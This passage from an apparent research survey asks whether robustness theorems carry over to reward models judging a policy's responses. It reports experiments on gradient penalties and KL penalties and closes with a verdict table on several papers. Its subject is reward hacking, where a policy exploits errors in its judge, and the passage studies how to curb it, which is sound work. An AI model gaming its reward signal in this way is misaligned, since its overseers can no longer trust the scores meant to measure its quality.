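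The proof also needs a way to measure distance between responses, and it assumes that the policy's outputs are continuous and normally distributed around an average output, which is not true of language models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps through a model's internal representations. They concede that for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, true quality arguably jumps, whereas the proof assumes it changes gradually.

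The method works better than its theory suggests. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on chatbot prompts reached a win rate of 59.2% with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The whole procedure was repeated three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a newly trained judge each time. The gradient penalty helped most when the judge was weak. With the most accurate judge, a KL penalty with a periodically refreshed reference did slightly better. In a separate summarization run, the size of the gradient and the judge's loss on the policy's current responses fell together.

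These results support the link between flatness and accuracy for the judges tested, but the theorem does not imply it.

### Verdicts

| Result | How it uses distance | Verdict for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy conflicts with robustness (Tsipras and colleagues) | The attacker changes every weak feature slightly | Fails. Under a KL limit, the more accurate judge in their task is the more robust one |
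| Fewer errors mean a lower worst-case error rate (Hu and colleagues) | Not at all | Holds for accept-or-reject judges, if the error rate comes from the reference policy's responses. Does not cover graded scores |
| Separated classes allow accuracy and robustness together (Yang and colleagues) | Classes must lie at least $2r$ apart | The condition fails for text. A judge with no errors on the reference policy's responses would be safe without it, but no test can establish that |
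| Smoothing certificates (Cohen and colleagues) | The guarantee covers a ball around one input | The ball is of no use against new responses. A version based on KL divergence holds, but only for a few nats |
| Stable signs of advantages (Ono and colleagues) | Limits the change to the judge's parameters | Holds for any response, but a stable sign can be wrong |
| Errors under noise imply nearby errors (Ford and colleagues) | Normally distributed noise and straight-line distance | The formula fails. The idea survives, with sampling in place of noise and $\log(1/p)$ in place of distance |
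| Distributionally robust judges (Mandal and colleagues) | Not at all, since they limit total variation | The setting is right, but accuracy collapsed at shifts that a policy easily exceeds |
| Flat optima imply fewer judge errors (Ackermann and colleagues) | True quality must change gradually with distance between responses | Unproven for language models, although the method reduces hacking in experiments |
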